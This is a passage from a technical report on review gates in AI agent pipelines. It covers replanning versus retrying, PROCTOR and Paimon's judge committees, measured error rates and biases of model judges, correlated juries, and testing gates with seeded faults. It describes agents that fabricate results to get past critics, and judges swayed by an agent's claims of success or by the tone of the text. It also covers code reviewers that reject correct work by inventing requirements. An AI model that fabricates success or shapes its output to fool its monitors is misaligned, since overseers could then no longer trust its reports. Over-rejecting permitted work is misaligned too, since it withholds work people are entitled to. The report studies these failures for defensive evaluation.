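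For the summary, σ is close to zero because nobody has relied on the plan, and a new plan takes little work to make, so starting again is reasonable. Starting again would be less reasonable if the client had approved the outline. Tewari shows that when the cost of replanning is zero, the only reason to keep a worse plan is that others depend on it. Numerical tests of the model confirm its mathematics, but they don't show that real agents' costs follow its assumptions.

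Experiments show that repairing part of a plan can preserve more of it, or take fewer model calls, than replanning from scratch. Yuan and colleagues compared two ways of fixing a disrupted itinerary. In one, a language model and a constraint solver replanned the whole trip, and in the other, a classical planner repaired only the affected part. With its best model, full replanning handled 485 of 500 cases correctly, and repair handled 484. Successful full replans kept about 65% of the original itinerary, while repairs kept 93%. *SAGE* (2026), a planning system for agents, edits only the part of the plan for the failed sub-goal. It recovered from failures as often as whole-plan replanning did, with 2.4 to 3.3 times fewer model calls. However, *SAGE* never replans steps that have already run. If an agent fetches the wrong filing, that step has already run and looks successful, so a system with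 this rule would have to add a second fetch to the remaining steps.

An agent can decide for itself whether to resume a failed plan or start over. With the replanning prompt in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), the model assesses whether the plan is worth saving, then either continues from the last successful action or starts over. If that action succeeded at the wrong thing, continuing from it preserves the mistake.

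### PROCTOR: separate roles and an overriding check

Wahi built PROCTOR to improve the prompts of agents that review contracts, check compliance and rate code. Each patch under review is a proposed change to one of those prompts. Wahi designed the system in response to failures such as the placeholder prompt that won because of a default score. No component can both propose a patch and apply it.

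| Role | Task | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Critic | Diagnoses why training cases failed | May not propose prompt text |
| Optimizer (the worker) | Drafts a patch from the diagnosis | Cannot run tests or apply the patch |
| Teacher (the judge) | Grades the patch against a rubric | Cannot write or apply patches |
| Orchestrator | Runs checks and tests, applies patches, keeps the records | Can apply only patches that pass the checks and the Teacher |

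The Critic, Optimizer and Teacher have no tools and cannot see the file system. They start each iteration with no memory of earlier ones, so all progress is recorded in the prompt and the Orchestrator's scorecard, which people can read.

A patch can fail at three points, each with its own feedback loop:

- If a mechanical check fails, the Orchestrator gives the Optimizer the exact reason. The Teacher doesn't see the patch until it passes.
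- If the Teacher rejects the patch, its criticism goes to the Optimizer. The revised patch goes through the mechanical checks again before it returns to the Teacher.
- If the pass rate on the training cases drops after the Orchestrator applies the patch, the newly failing cases go to the Critic, which diagnoses what the patch broke. The Optimizer then tries to fix the original problem without causing the new one. The Teacher receives both sets of failures, because it might otherwise reject a correct repair as irrelevant.

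Each loop allows at most three attempts. After that, the Orchestrator abandons the iteration and restores the last prompt that worked. The whole process stops when three iterations in a row bring no improvement.

Only a drop in the pass rate leads to a new diagnosis. After a failed check or a rejection by the Teacher, the Optimizer redrafts the patch, but the Critic's diagnosis stays the same. If that diagnosis is wrong, these loops have the wrong-year problem, because they produce better-written patches for something that wasn't the cause. The first chance to correct the diagnosis is the next iteration, which has a fresh Critic.

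The acceptance rule has two parts:

- Apply the patch only if M = 1 and T = 1.
- Keep it only if R(new prompt) ≥ R(old prompt).

M is 1 if every mechanical check passes, T is 1 if the Teacher approves, and R is the share of training cases that pass. Either a failed mechanical check or a rejection by the Teacher is enough to block the patch. The checks reject a patch that adds more than one example, makes more than two edits to the instructions (five if the Critic has called for restructuring), breaks the prompt's format, or tells the agent to read files, browse or run commands.

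Over roughly 50 iterations on ten test suites, Wahi counts 13 rejections and reversals by these deterministic gates.

| Reason | Number |
|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after the patch was in place | 6 |
| The patch told the agent to use tools | 3 |
| The patch added too many examples | 2 |
| The patch replaced the rubric with placeholder text | 1 |
| An agent passed a test case designed to be impossible | 1 |

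The six patches that lowered the pass rate had all passed the mechanical checks and received the Teacher's approval. One of them cut a suite's pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. In this report's terms, they are false approvals by the judge, and only running the tests exposed them. The figures don't give the Teacher's catch rate because they leave out how many patches it rejected and how many of those were bad.

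The total of 13 may also overstate what the gates stopped. It includes the placeholder prompt, which the selection gate had promoted. Both rejections for too many examples happened because the Optimizer's instructions allowed three examples and four edits, while the checks, in a separate file, allowed one example and two edits. A worker could follow its instructions and still be rejected under a rule it had never received. Reversals can also be mistaken. Most suites had fewer than 20 cases, and rerunning an unchanged suite could change the result by one case, which is enough to make a harmless patch look like a regression.

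Most iterations needed no intervention. In a run on the largest suite, which had 100 cases, the first draft passed every check and the Teacher's review, and no regression followed.

### A committee that can fail a subtask

Paimon, the simulation system, uses a committee of critics instead of a single judge. The committee reviews each script from the agent that writes molecular dynamics scripts before the job uses any computing time. It reviews the other agents' results before their subtasks can finish. Each critic sees the agent's full history, including its instructions, tool calls and outputs, and votes Pass, Concern, Reject or Malicious. Malicious means the agent knows it has not succeeded and is making up results to get past the checks.

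Code turns the critics' votes into a verdict. Any Malicious vote gives Fail. Otherwise, the verdict is Revise if any critic votes Reject or more than half vote Concern, and Pass if not. Park and colleagues used two critics, so a single Concern vote is only half, and the agent has to revise only if both critics vote Concern or at least one votes Reject.

After a Revise verdict, another model summarizes the objections for the agent. In one task, the critics compared a script with the software's documentation and found that the script lacked an option called `virial`. Without that option, the simulation would run normally but give a wrong heat flux. The agent added it, and the new script passed. The criticism was specific, and the agent could act on it without changing the plan.

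If the committee still requests revisions after two turns, the framework marks the subtask as failed and does not release the last version. It then clears the agent's memory and retries the subtask once. If the retry also fails, the orchestrator receives a report with a summary of the committee's last criticism. The orchestrator controls the plan, so it can respond to a failure that more attempts could not fix by going back to an earlier stage or dropping the subtask.

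PROCTOR's Optimizer keeps the conversation going during retries, so the Teacher's objections accumulate. Wahi warns that a patch approved on the third attempt may be better, or may only be better at satisfying the Teacher. Clearing the agent's memory, as Paimon does, reduces that risk but probably also discards useful criticism. Neither paper compares the two approaches.

### Has anyone measured retrying against replanning?

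The closest experiment is in *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025). Its system, VeriMAP, has a planner that divides a task into steps and writes tests for each step at the same time. Some tests are Python code and others are instructions for a judge, and a step passes only if it passes every test. A failing step gets up to three attempts. If they all fail, the planner receives the old plan and a record of the failure, which covers the failed step and two generations of the steps it depended on. The planner then writes a new plan, and execution restarts from the beginning. If the task still fails after five rounds of planning, the system returns a failure report.

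(The published pseudocode contains a mistake that would matter in a real gate. After replanning, it jumps back to a point before the line that sets the round counter to zero, so taken literally the limit of five would never apply.)

Xu and colleagues compare the full system with a single-pass version and attribute the difference to replanning. Accuracy on a set of hard programming tasks was 40.5% with the full system and 31.1% with the single pass. On olympiad mathematics, it was 41.2% and 32.0%. But the single-pass version also had no retries and passed failed output to the next step, so the difference combines the effects of retrying, replanning and holding back rejected work. The agents and judges also ran on GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, so the sizes of these gains are dated.

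One baseline in the same study used a general-purpose judge that checked each step against its instructions and hardly ever rejected work. On the hard programming tasks, 28.4% of the final answers were correct, and the judge wrongly approved the other 71.6%. Accuracy was the same with and without retries and replanning.

The other experiments don't separate the effects of rewriting the output and changing the plan either. Yuan and colleagues and *SAGE* compare ways of changing a plan, and *Soteria* compares plans written whole with plans built from parts. A direct test would give the same rejected work to two versions of a pipeline with the same judge and the same number of model calls. One version could only rewrite the output, and the other could only change the plan. The test would also report results separately for faults in the writing and faults in the plan, since an average over both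 would depend mainly on how common each kind was in the test set.

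## How often do model judges pass bad work, and why?

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) measured how well language models judge feedback on students' code. Fourteen models each wrote feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs, which high-school students had written for 69 assignments. The same 14 models then judged all the feedback, marking each comment valid or invalid. Human experts labelled the comments from six of the models and found about 7.5% invalid, because they gave wrong advice or referred to code that was not in the program.

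Most of the judges rejected fewer than 4% of the valid comments and fewer than 25% of the invalid ones, so their discrimination was below 0.25. The judges ranged from GPT-4 to 2025 releases such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so these rates are for an earlier generation of models.

The table applies these rates to 1,000 comments, of which 75 are invalid.

| Gate | Catch rate | False-rejection rate | Discrimination | Correct verdicts | Invalid share of what passes |
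|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stub that approves everything | 0% | 0% | 0 | 925 | 7.5% |
| Judge at the limits above | 25% | 4% | 0.21 | 907 | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.5% | 16.2% | 0.37 | 815 | 4.3% |

Ranking the judges by agreement with the experts again favours the stub, and it puts Gemini 2.5 Pro last even though that model removes the most bad work. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had already warned about this measure in *Judging the Judges*. Some of their judges of trivia answers agreed with humans more than 90% of the time but still gave a model an overall score more than 10 points away from the human one.

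Jain and colleagues first tried a majority vote of the 14 judges, which caught only 19.2% of the invalid comments. When each judge is more likely to miss a fault than to catch it, a majority is even more likely to miss it. For example, a majority vote of three independent judges that each catch 25% of faults would catch about 16%. So the team tried a minority veto, rejecting any comment that at least four judges called invalid. This raised the catch rate to 30.9%, with a false-rejection rate of 4.5%, but the team needed human labels to choose the threshold of four. No veto could catch the roughly one quarter of invalid comments that all 14 judges approved.

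The other remedy corrects the judges' approval shares statistically. It uses the same relationship as the Rogan-Gladen formula, but estimates the judges' error rates together with each writer's share of valid comments. It finds the values that best fit the 196 observed approval shares, one for each pairing of 14 writers with 14 judges, using human labels for some writers to anchor the estimates. Without labels, the largest error in a writer's estimated share was 15.8 percentage points. With labels for five writers, it was 1.2 points, compared with 2.8 for the best veto. Like the Rogan-Gladen formula, the method estimates how many comments are invalid but doesn't identify them, so a gate can't use it to decide which comments to reject.

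### Checking something easier

Several studies trace lenient verdicts to judges that check something easier than what they were asked to assess. Wahi found that judges of code gave too much credit for clear names, tidy structure and helpful comments, and too little weight to defects that show only when the program runs. A judge can see those features at once, but to find such a defect it has to work out what the code will do.

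In *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for judges of agents that operate a computer, false approvals outnumbered false rejections by three to one across all judges and by about two to one for the strongest. These ratios also depend on how many failed runs the benchmark contains. The judges relied far more on the agent's account than on the screenshots, so they tended to approve failed runs that ended with the agent claiming success.

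*FACTWASH* (2026) studies AI systems that leave out the original's doubts when they store notes for later use, so that a rumour is recorded as a fact. A judge had to decide whether each note would mislead a reader. It missed 14 of the 20 notes that a labeller had flagged, giving reasons such as "the memory accurately captures the core fact". The judge had checked whether each note kept the original claim and overlooked the missing uncertainty. Moving from Claude Haiku 4.5 to Sonnet 5 narrowed the gap between the judge and the labeller but did not close it. The test used only one prompt, and clearer wording might improve the results.

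Telling a model to check for specific faults helps, but not always enough. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, inserted 145 errors into 55 research papers and had two open models from late 2024 and early 2025 review them. The models found 12.1% of the errors, and 22.2% when the prompt told them to cross-check numbers, claims and figures. On papers without inserted errors, human reviewers' scores averaged 3.4 for clear rejections and 6.8 for clear acceptances, while the models, reading only the text, averaged between 7.0 and 7.2 for every group. A gate using the models' scores could hardly separate good papers from bad at any threshold.

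The wording of the question a judge is asked can matter more than the choice of model. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) had judges rate explanations of why a system had denied a request. When a denial had several causes, an explanation could name a true one and still mislead, because fixing that one alone would not get the request approved. Asked whether the reasons were correct, three current judges gave 84% to 89% of explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5, and they scored a useful explanation above a misleading one only 56% to 62% of the time, where chance is 50%. Asked whether acting on the explanation would work, GPT-6 Luna scored the useful one higher 97% of the time and Gemma-4-31B 92%, but Qwen3.8-27B managed only 67%. The first ratings were arguably not wrong, because the judges had been asked about correctness rather than usefulness.

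A rubric can also lack a category for a fault that the judge detects. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. Its judge could mark only whether the agent understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's voice, and personalized the reply. Half of the 30 recurring faults that human reviewers confirmed, such as losing track of the cart, fitted none of these categories. The judge often flagged them anyway. In 220 conversations, it wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs. Of these, 114 were about order confirmations or the cart, and the judge filed 113 of them under brand voice.

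None of the notes blocked anything, because the gate didn't read the judge's scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a hard-coded rule. In one batch of 100 conversations it caught none of the 23 defects that human reviewers found. A better judge would have changed nothing here. The team needed more categories in the rubric and a gate that acted on them. (Judges can fail at the last step too: Anthropic has described an evaluator that found faults and then excused them.)

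### Errors that only the source reveals

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) measured how much worse judges assess factual claims when they can't see the source document. Without the document, balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587, which corresponds to discrimination of 0.13 to 0.17. With it, discrimination rose to 0.55 to 0.59. Stronger judges did not make up for the missing document.

Without the source document, the judge in that test also rejected too many supported claims. Giving it the document cut its false-rejection rate on those claims from 43% to 15%. A judge that can't check a claim has to guess from how plausible it sounds, so a true but surprising figure looks as suspicious as a false one. On another set, which had 400 answers and 562 marked errors, Gemini 2.5 Flash found 173 errors with the source that it had missed without it, and missed 25 that it had found without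 it. The size of that gain depends on how closely a complaint must match a marked error to count.

### Length, tone and other surface features

Some wrong verdicts come from a lack of knowledge or skill. Others come from features that should not count at all. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, reserve the word "bias" for the latter and built a benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, to measure it. It covers 12 biases in four groups:

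- surface quality: length, citations, formatting, confident wording, flattery, emotional tone and specific-looking detail
- context: a claim that most people prefer one answer, or a phrase that makes the second answer look like a considered correction of the first
- presentation: the order of the answers
- identity: a stated gender or race

Each test starts with two answers that humans have compared. For the surface features, a model rewrites the worse answer to add the feature and the better one to remove it, and a second model checks that the better answer is still better. The share of originally correct verdicts that became wrong ranged from 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 42.4% for Prometheus-7B-V2.0, a model fine-tuned for judging. General-purpose models mostly did better than models trained as judges, and those that reason at length did best. Accuracy on the unaltered pairs was a poor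 predictor of bias. Two reward models, which score answers for use in training, were both about 83% accurate on those pairs, but one changed 23.3% of its correct verdicts and the other 11.4%.

The measure probably overstates bias in the stronger judges. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 correct verdicts to wrong ones but also 291 wrong ones to correct ones, so its accuracy fell by only about two percentage points. Some of those changes may be due to chance.

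Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, sent each original prompt twice and counted a bias only to the extent that a feature changed more verdicts than repetition alone did. They tested five models from 2026: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. Some old weaknesses had nearly disappeared or had reversed. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padded answers, but the 2026 models marked them down.

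Tone still mattered on questions with definite answers, where padding and emotional rewriting lowered the five judges' average accuracy from 94–98% to 77–84%. One of the better answers, rewritten in an angry tone, began "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?" and still gave the right sum. The judges also marked down answers with invented citations, even when those answers were better. That may be sound judgement, since the citations were fake and some were implausible. The emotional rewrites may also have made answers less clear, which is a fair reason to mark them down.

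The judges in both studies compared two answers, while most gates review one draft at a time, so the rates do not carry over directly. A bias toward a feature still leads a gate to approve bad work that has it, and a bias against a feature leads it to reject good work that has it. The text under review is part of the judge's input, so its writer can influence the verdict, by accident or on purpose.

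### The judge's own answers

Using one model as both worker and judge adds a bias towards its own output. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models ranked answers to medical questions, including their own. A model that ranks its own answer first may have written the best one, so the study compared each judge's ranking of its own answer with the other judges' rankings of it. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did, even judges whose answers rarely came first.

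Hiding the author's name did not remove the bias, and revealing the name made it about 8% smaller. The study concludes that a model favours the kind of answer it would write, whether or not it knows who wrote the answer. This suggests a further problem for gates that use the same model as worker and judge. If the worker makes a mistake because the model has a fact wrong, the judge has the same fact wrong.

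Clear criteria reduce self-preference bias somewhat. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found less of it on criteria that are easier to verify, such as whether an answer followed its instructions. The bias is also not universal. The same paper found no strong self-preference in the Llama models, and *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark of child-safety risks, found no strong pattern of leading models judging their own families more leniently.

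### Order, chance and a new judge

When a judge compares two pieces of work, swapping their order should not change which one wins. Lukassen and colleagues found that, beyond chance, swapping changed at most 6 in 100 verdicts for the 2026 models they tested, compared with 37 and 21 for two older ones. Other recent results are much worse. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports that swapping changed between 24% and 53% of verdicts on summaries for four open models that had to pick a winner. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.2 was inconsistent on 55.6% of the pairs in one dataset.

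These studies used different models and different pairs. When two long texts are almost equally good and the judge can't call a tie, their order may determine which one it picks. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that larger models and longer reasoning greatly reduce this effect. A gate avoids the effect when it reviews a single draft, but not when the judge picks the best of several attempts. The closest risk with a single long draft is that the judge may use a passage in the middle less well than one at the start. The same study found that models that reason before answering performed almost equally well wherever the information was.

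Judges also contradict themselves on identical input. Language models normally choose words partly at random, to a degree set by a parameter called temperature. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two small older models on 29 questions. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the share of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini. The remaining variation probably comes from the provider's computers, where rounding and the grouping of requests can alter a close choice. *Jagged Judges* (2026) reports that leading models change 2% to 9% of their verdicts. The five 2026 judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested repeated 91% to 98% of their verdicts on open-ended questions and 97% to nearly 100% on questions with definite answers. A borderline draft may therefore pass one day and fail another, and a rejected draft may pass when resubmitted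 unchanged.

Replacing the judge with a newer or larger model does not reliably fix the problem. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 and four successive MiniMax releases on four datasets. Only the step from the smallest Qwen3 to the next size brought a clear gain, and only on two of the datasets. On LLMBar, a set of answer pairs designed to mislead judges, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 61.7%. No MiniMax release was reliably better than the one before it, and no judge was best on every dataset. The stronger judges were less biased, but some bias remained. Swapping the order of the two answers changed 32.0% of the smallest Qwen3's verdicts and 14.7% of the latest MiniMax model's.

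### Why more judges add little

Several judges can cancel out one another's mistakes only if they make different ones. Suppose each of three judges has the same rates as the judge in the financial-summary example, 70% and 10%.

| Panel | Rule for rejecting | Catch rate | False-rejection rate | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | Its own verdict | 70% | 10% | 0.60 |
| Three independent judges | At least two reject | 78% | 3% | 0.76 |
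| Three independent judges | Any one rejects | 97% | 27% | 0.70 |
| Three judges with correlation 0.7 | At least two reject | 73% | 8% | 0.65 |
| Three judges with correlation 0.7 | Any one rejects | 78% | 15% | 0.63 |
| Three judges that always agree | Either rule | 70% | 10% | 0.60 |

In the rows with a correlation of 0.7, the three judges share one verdict on a random 70% of drafts and vote independently on the rest. Most of the benefit of the extra judges is lost, but running three still costs three times as much as running one.

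A correlation of 0.7 between judges' errors is realistic. Yang and colleagues formed juries by asking one model for several verdicts on the same item. On LLMBar, the correlation between errors was 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models and 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3. With the smallest Qwen3, juries of one, three and five were right 46.3%, 47.5% and 48.2% of the time. These results are weak evidence about the effect of correlation, because majority voting would not improve a judge that is right less than half the time, even if its errors were independent. A broader test across juries of this kind on LLMBar is more convincing. Predictions that assumed independent errors were typically off by 7.8 percentage points, while predictions that allowed for the measured correlation were typically off by 0.8.

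Mixing different models helps, but less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. A standard formula from survey statistics turns the average correlation between judges' errors into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)

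The average correlation was 0.391, which gives 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. The panel was right on 72.0% of the questions and its best member on 71.8%. On a second dataset, the best member was right on 84.2% and the panel on 77.7%. When the panel was unanimous, it was still wrong 9% of the time. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included questions on which people disagree, so some of these shared errors may be defensible readings.

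In *SynthAVE* (2026), which checks labels for online shopping data, a panel of 21 judge configurations beat every individual judge, even though it amounted to only about 2.6 independent votes. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a model from another family helped more than adding another prompt for the same model.

Shared mistakes also explain why a veto can catch only so many invalid comments. If 14 independent judges each caught 20% of the invalid comments, only about 4% would get past all 14, but about a quarter got past all the judges that Jain and colleagues tested.

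### Judges that reject too much

Other judges reject good work. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) asked models whether short programs met a written requirement, and found that they often rejected correct ones. The models invented requirements, raised concerns about extreme inputs that the task did not mention, treated speed as mandatory, or objected to harmless rounding. Asking the models to explain their verdicts and propose fixes raised the average false-rejection rate from 41.9% to 60.7%.

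Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the study with six current models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, and also checked the answer key. One of the original benchmarks defined its tests but never ran them, so the answer key counted every program that loaded as correct, including 252 with bugs.

After the first round of corrections, the false-rejection rate was 10.6% for a bare verdict and 16.0% with an explanation and a fix. Farrag examined the "correct" programs that the judges had rejected and found that many were defective. Correcting those labels as well lowered the rates to 3.7% and 5.9%. The judges missed only about 1% of the buggy programs, so discrimination was around 0.95.

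That is far better than the catch rates below 25% in the student-feedback study. Newer models are one likely reason. Another is the task, since a short program with a written requirement and a planted bug gives the judge everything it needs, while the failures described earlier often depended on missing evidence or a badly chosen question. No one has run the same judges on both tasks, so we can't tell how much each reason contributes. Some current judges do worse on code. Farrag cites a test of 12 current models on hardware designs, where false-rejection rates ran from 2% to 59%, although all but one of the models missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs.

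A false rejection can waste time and also lead a worker to break correct work. When the judges in Farrag's study rejected a correct program, 29% of their proposed fixes failed the tests or did not run.

False rejections also affect how people treat the gate. If a judge catches 99% of bad programs and wrongly rejects 3.7% of good ones, a batch of 100 programs with 10 bad ones produces about 13 rejections, of which 3 are wrong. If only 2 of the 100 are bad, nearly two-thirds of the same judge's rejections are wrong. Farrag also cites a study of open-source development in which developers dismissed most of the comments from AI review agents. Dismissing a comment doesn't prove that it was mistaken, but people who keep seeing mistaken rejections may start to override the gate without reading its reasons, and so let through bad work that the judge had caught.

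## How can a team show that its gate rejects what it should?

The judges in the studies above caught anywhere from less than a quarter of the bad work to nearly all of it, depending on the model, the task and the evidence they had. Published rates are therefore a poor guide to any particular gate, and a team has to test its own. It can gather four kinds of evidence, in this order:

| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
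|---|---|---|
| Wiring test | A rejection stops the work and starts a retry | Whether the judge ever rejects anything |
| Known-bad and known-good cases | Which faults the judge catches, and how much good work it rejects | How common those faults are, or how it handles faults nobody thought to include |
| Human-labelled sample of real work | Both error rates on the work the gate really sees | Rare faults, or the effect of later changes |
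| Rejection rates after release | That something has changed | What has changed, or whether the verdicts are right |

### The wiring test

A wiring test replaces the judge with code that returns a rejection, then checks what the rest of the pipeline does. For the financial summary it could look like this:

```python
def test_rejected_draft_is_held_and_rewritten():
    judge = FakeModel(['{"state": "retry", "issues": "Growth is 2%, not 12%"}',
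                       '{"state": "approved", "issues": ""}'])
    writer = FakeModel(["first draft", "second draft"])

    sent = run_pipeline(REQUEST, judge=judge, writer=writer)

    assert sent == ["second draft"]              # the first draft went nowhere
    assert "Growth is 2%" in writer.prompts[1]   # the writer got the criticism
    assert "second draft" in judge.prompts[1]    # the judge saw the new version
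```

`FakeModel` returns the listed replies in order and records the prompts it receives. If the pipeline ignores the verdict, the first draft appears in `sent` and the test fails.

The fake replaces only the call to the model. The test uses the real parser, routing and storage because most of the accidental approvals described earlier came from them. A test that replaced the whole review function would miss a parser that finds "CORRECT" inside "INCORRECT". The test should also use production settings. Honegumi RAG Assistant, for example, would pass this kind of test in its default mode with the reviewer on, but fail it with streaming on.

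A few more forced replies cover the other ways out of the loop:

| Forced reply | What the pipeline should do |
|---|---|
| "retry" every time | Ask a person after six drafts (three attempts on each of two plans) |
| "failed" | Send nothing |
| Empty or unreadable text | Call the judge again, then hold the draft and log "not reviewed" |
| Network error | The same |

A team can repeat these tests at every code change, but the tests would also pass if the real judge approved everything. A sensible next step is to run the real judge once on something absurd, such as an empty draft or a summary of the wrong company. If the judge approves it, there is no point in building a larger test set yet.

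### Seeded faults and mutation testing

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. Two experts should independently reach the same verdict on each task, and the set should include cases where the behaviour under test should not occur. The advice is about testing agents, but it applies equally to judges. A gate that rejects everything would get a perfect score on a set of only bad drafts, so the set needs good drafts too.

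Most teams don't have enough real failures on file, so they plant some. The technique comes from mutation testing, which software engineers have used since the 1970s to check whether a program's tests catch faults. The engineer makes a small change that breaks the program, such as turning a plus into a minus, and runs the tests on this "mutant". If a test fails, the mutant is "killed". If every test passes, the mutant survives, and the engineer has found a kind of fault that the tests miss. For a review gate, the judge takes the place of the tests, and the share of mutants it rejects is the catch rate on seeded faults.

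*Breaking Models to Test the Judge* (Delcourt, Ben Chaaben and colleagues, 2026) applied this to judges of class diagrams, which show the main concepts in a system and how they relate. Each judge compared a diagram with a written description and listed the problems it found. The researchers took 50 diagrams and damaged them in 11 ways, such as removing a class, reversing a relationship or adding a concept from an unrelated field. They gave the resulting 547 damaged diagrams, called mutants, to six judges (three models with two prompts each).

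The judges caught 82.4% of the faults overall. The rate ranged from 62.3% for a missing attribute to 97.8% for an attribute from an unrelated field. The breakdown by fault type is more useful than the average, because a team can raise the average just by planting more of the easy faults.

The team also had people check the judges' complaints about ten undamaged diagrams, and the share of complaints they upheld partly disagreed with the share of seeded faults each judge caught. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.3-Codex caught nearly the same share of seeded faults, 86.6% and 87.1%, but people upheld only 35.5% of GPT-5 mini's complaints, against 63.7% for GPT-5.3-Codex. A judge can catch seeded faults just by complaining about everything. Across the six judges, the two measures had a correlation of 0.62 and ranked 11 of the 15 pairs of judges in the same order. With only six judges, a correlation of that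 size could easily be due to chance.

A team can fix this by also showing the judge the undamaged version. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026) tests judges that review an agent's plan before it runs, and pairs each faulty plan with a clean version. The judge sees the two in separate calls, as it would in use, and the study reports every catch rate with the result on the clean plans.

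### The trajectory-judge experiment

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows how far a catch rate can mislead without that comparison. Mohammadi simulates a support desk that handles refund requests. The agent is a fixed script that always follows the required procedure: verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy, check eligibility, refund the authorized amount or escalate, and reply. A second program makes one change to a correct run and replays it, so Mohammadi knows what is wrong with each faulty run and which clean run it came from. The 400 runs consist of 100 clean ones and 50 for each of six faults.

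The main comparison used one model, Qwen2.5 14B, in two roles. In the first, it saw only the customer's request and the final reply. In the second, it saw every step and had instructions to check each one. The table gives the share of runs it flagged.

| Seeded fault | Reply changes? | Judge of the reply | Judge of each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | No | 34% | 100% |
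| Reads the policy for an invented product | No | 34% | 100% |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | No | 74% | 100% |
| Refunds an unauthorized amount | No | 76% | 100% |
| Stops before acting | Yes | 100% | 96% |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 50% | 18% |
| None (clean runs) | – | 33% | 0% |

The first four faults don't change the reply, so the judge of the reply received the same input for each faulty run as for the matching clean run, and it gave both the same verdict every time. Its discrimination on these faults is zero, but anyone who saw only the 76% would think the gate worked fairly well.

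The rates differ between faults because the judge tended to flag refunds. It flagged 13 of 17 clean full-price refunds, but none of the 50 clean runs in three scenarios that end in escalation. The two faults with the higher rates occur only where a refund is due. Mohammadi repeated the test two months later with the same model on a newer version of the software that runs it. The rates on the four faults fell to between 20% and 26%, and discrimination was still zero.

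The comparison should also pair each faulty run with its own clean run. Over all six faults, the judge of the reply caught 61% of the faulty runs and wrongly flagged 33% of the clean ones. Subtracting these rates gives a discrimination of 0.28, but comparing each faulty run with its own clean run gives 0.16. The subtraction overstates discrimination largely because refund cases, which the judge tended to flag even without a fault, made up a larger share of the faulty runs than of the clean ones.

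The judge that checked each step caught all 200 hidden faults and flagged none of the 100 clean runs, but it often missed invented promises in the agent's reply. In one run the agent told the customer that it had "also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", though the run contained no subscription. The judge checked all six steps, found nothing wrong and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. Of four such invented promises, it caught the one about a voucher 8 times out of 8, and the other three once in 42.

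Mohammadi also tested separately the effects of showing the model the steps and telling it to check them. When the model saw every step but was told to judge only the reply, its discrimination on the hidden faults was 0.69, compared with 1.00 when it was told to check the steps. Telling it to check the steps without showing them had no effect.

A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged 297 of the 300 faulty runs and all 100 clean ones. Its 99% catch rate was the highest in the study, but its flags did not distinguish faulty runs from clean ones.

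Both models date from 2024, so the sizes of these effects are out of date. The zero still holds, because no judge can distinguish two identical inputs. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) found the same with six open models, most of them from 2025, on 416 seeded faults in tasks involving patient records. Judges that saw only the final answer had discrimination of about zero on faults that left it unchanged, and they flagged 56% of the correct runs. When judges saw the full run, including the data returned by the record system, and were told to examine each step, their overall discrimination was 0.75.

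As a control, Ghafouri added 60 runs with harmless edits, such as reordered fields or a trailing zero on a number. A judge that reacts to these is detecting tampering rather than faults. Reading the judges' reasons for a sample of 40 "safe" verdicts also showed that in nine, the judge had identified a contradiction between a reported value and the patient's record but passed the run anyway. A catch rate can't distinguish this failure from one where the judge missed the contradiction, and the two need different repairs.

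A team can also use seeded faults to learn which checks don't need a model. In *From Prose to Properties* (2026), ordinary code found all 553 faults planted in records of research claims. A model judge with the same evidence found 61.8% of them, and 57.7% when it also had a calculator, which it rarely used properly.

### Do seeded faults resemble real ones?

The usual objection to testing a gate with planted faults is that people plant the faults they can think of, while workers make other ones. Mohammadi's study provides some direct evidence from 60 further runs in which Qwen2.5 14B played the agent in place of the script. Automatic checks found 13 of these runs faulty, always because the agent had stopped too early. The judge that reviewed each step caught 6 of these 13, compared with 44 of the 50 early stops planted in its latest test.

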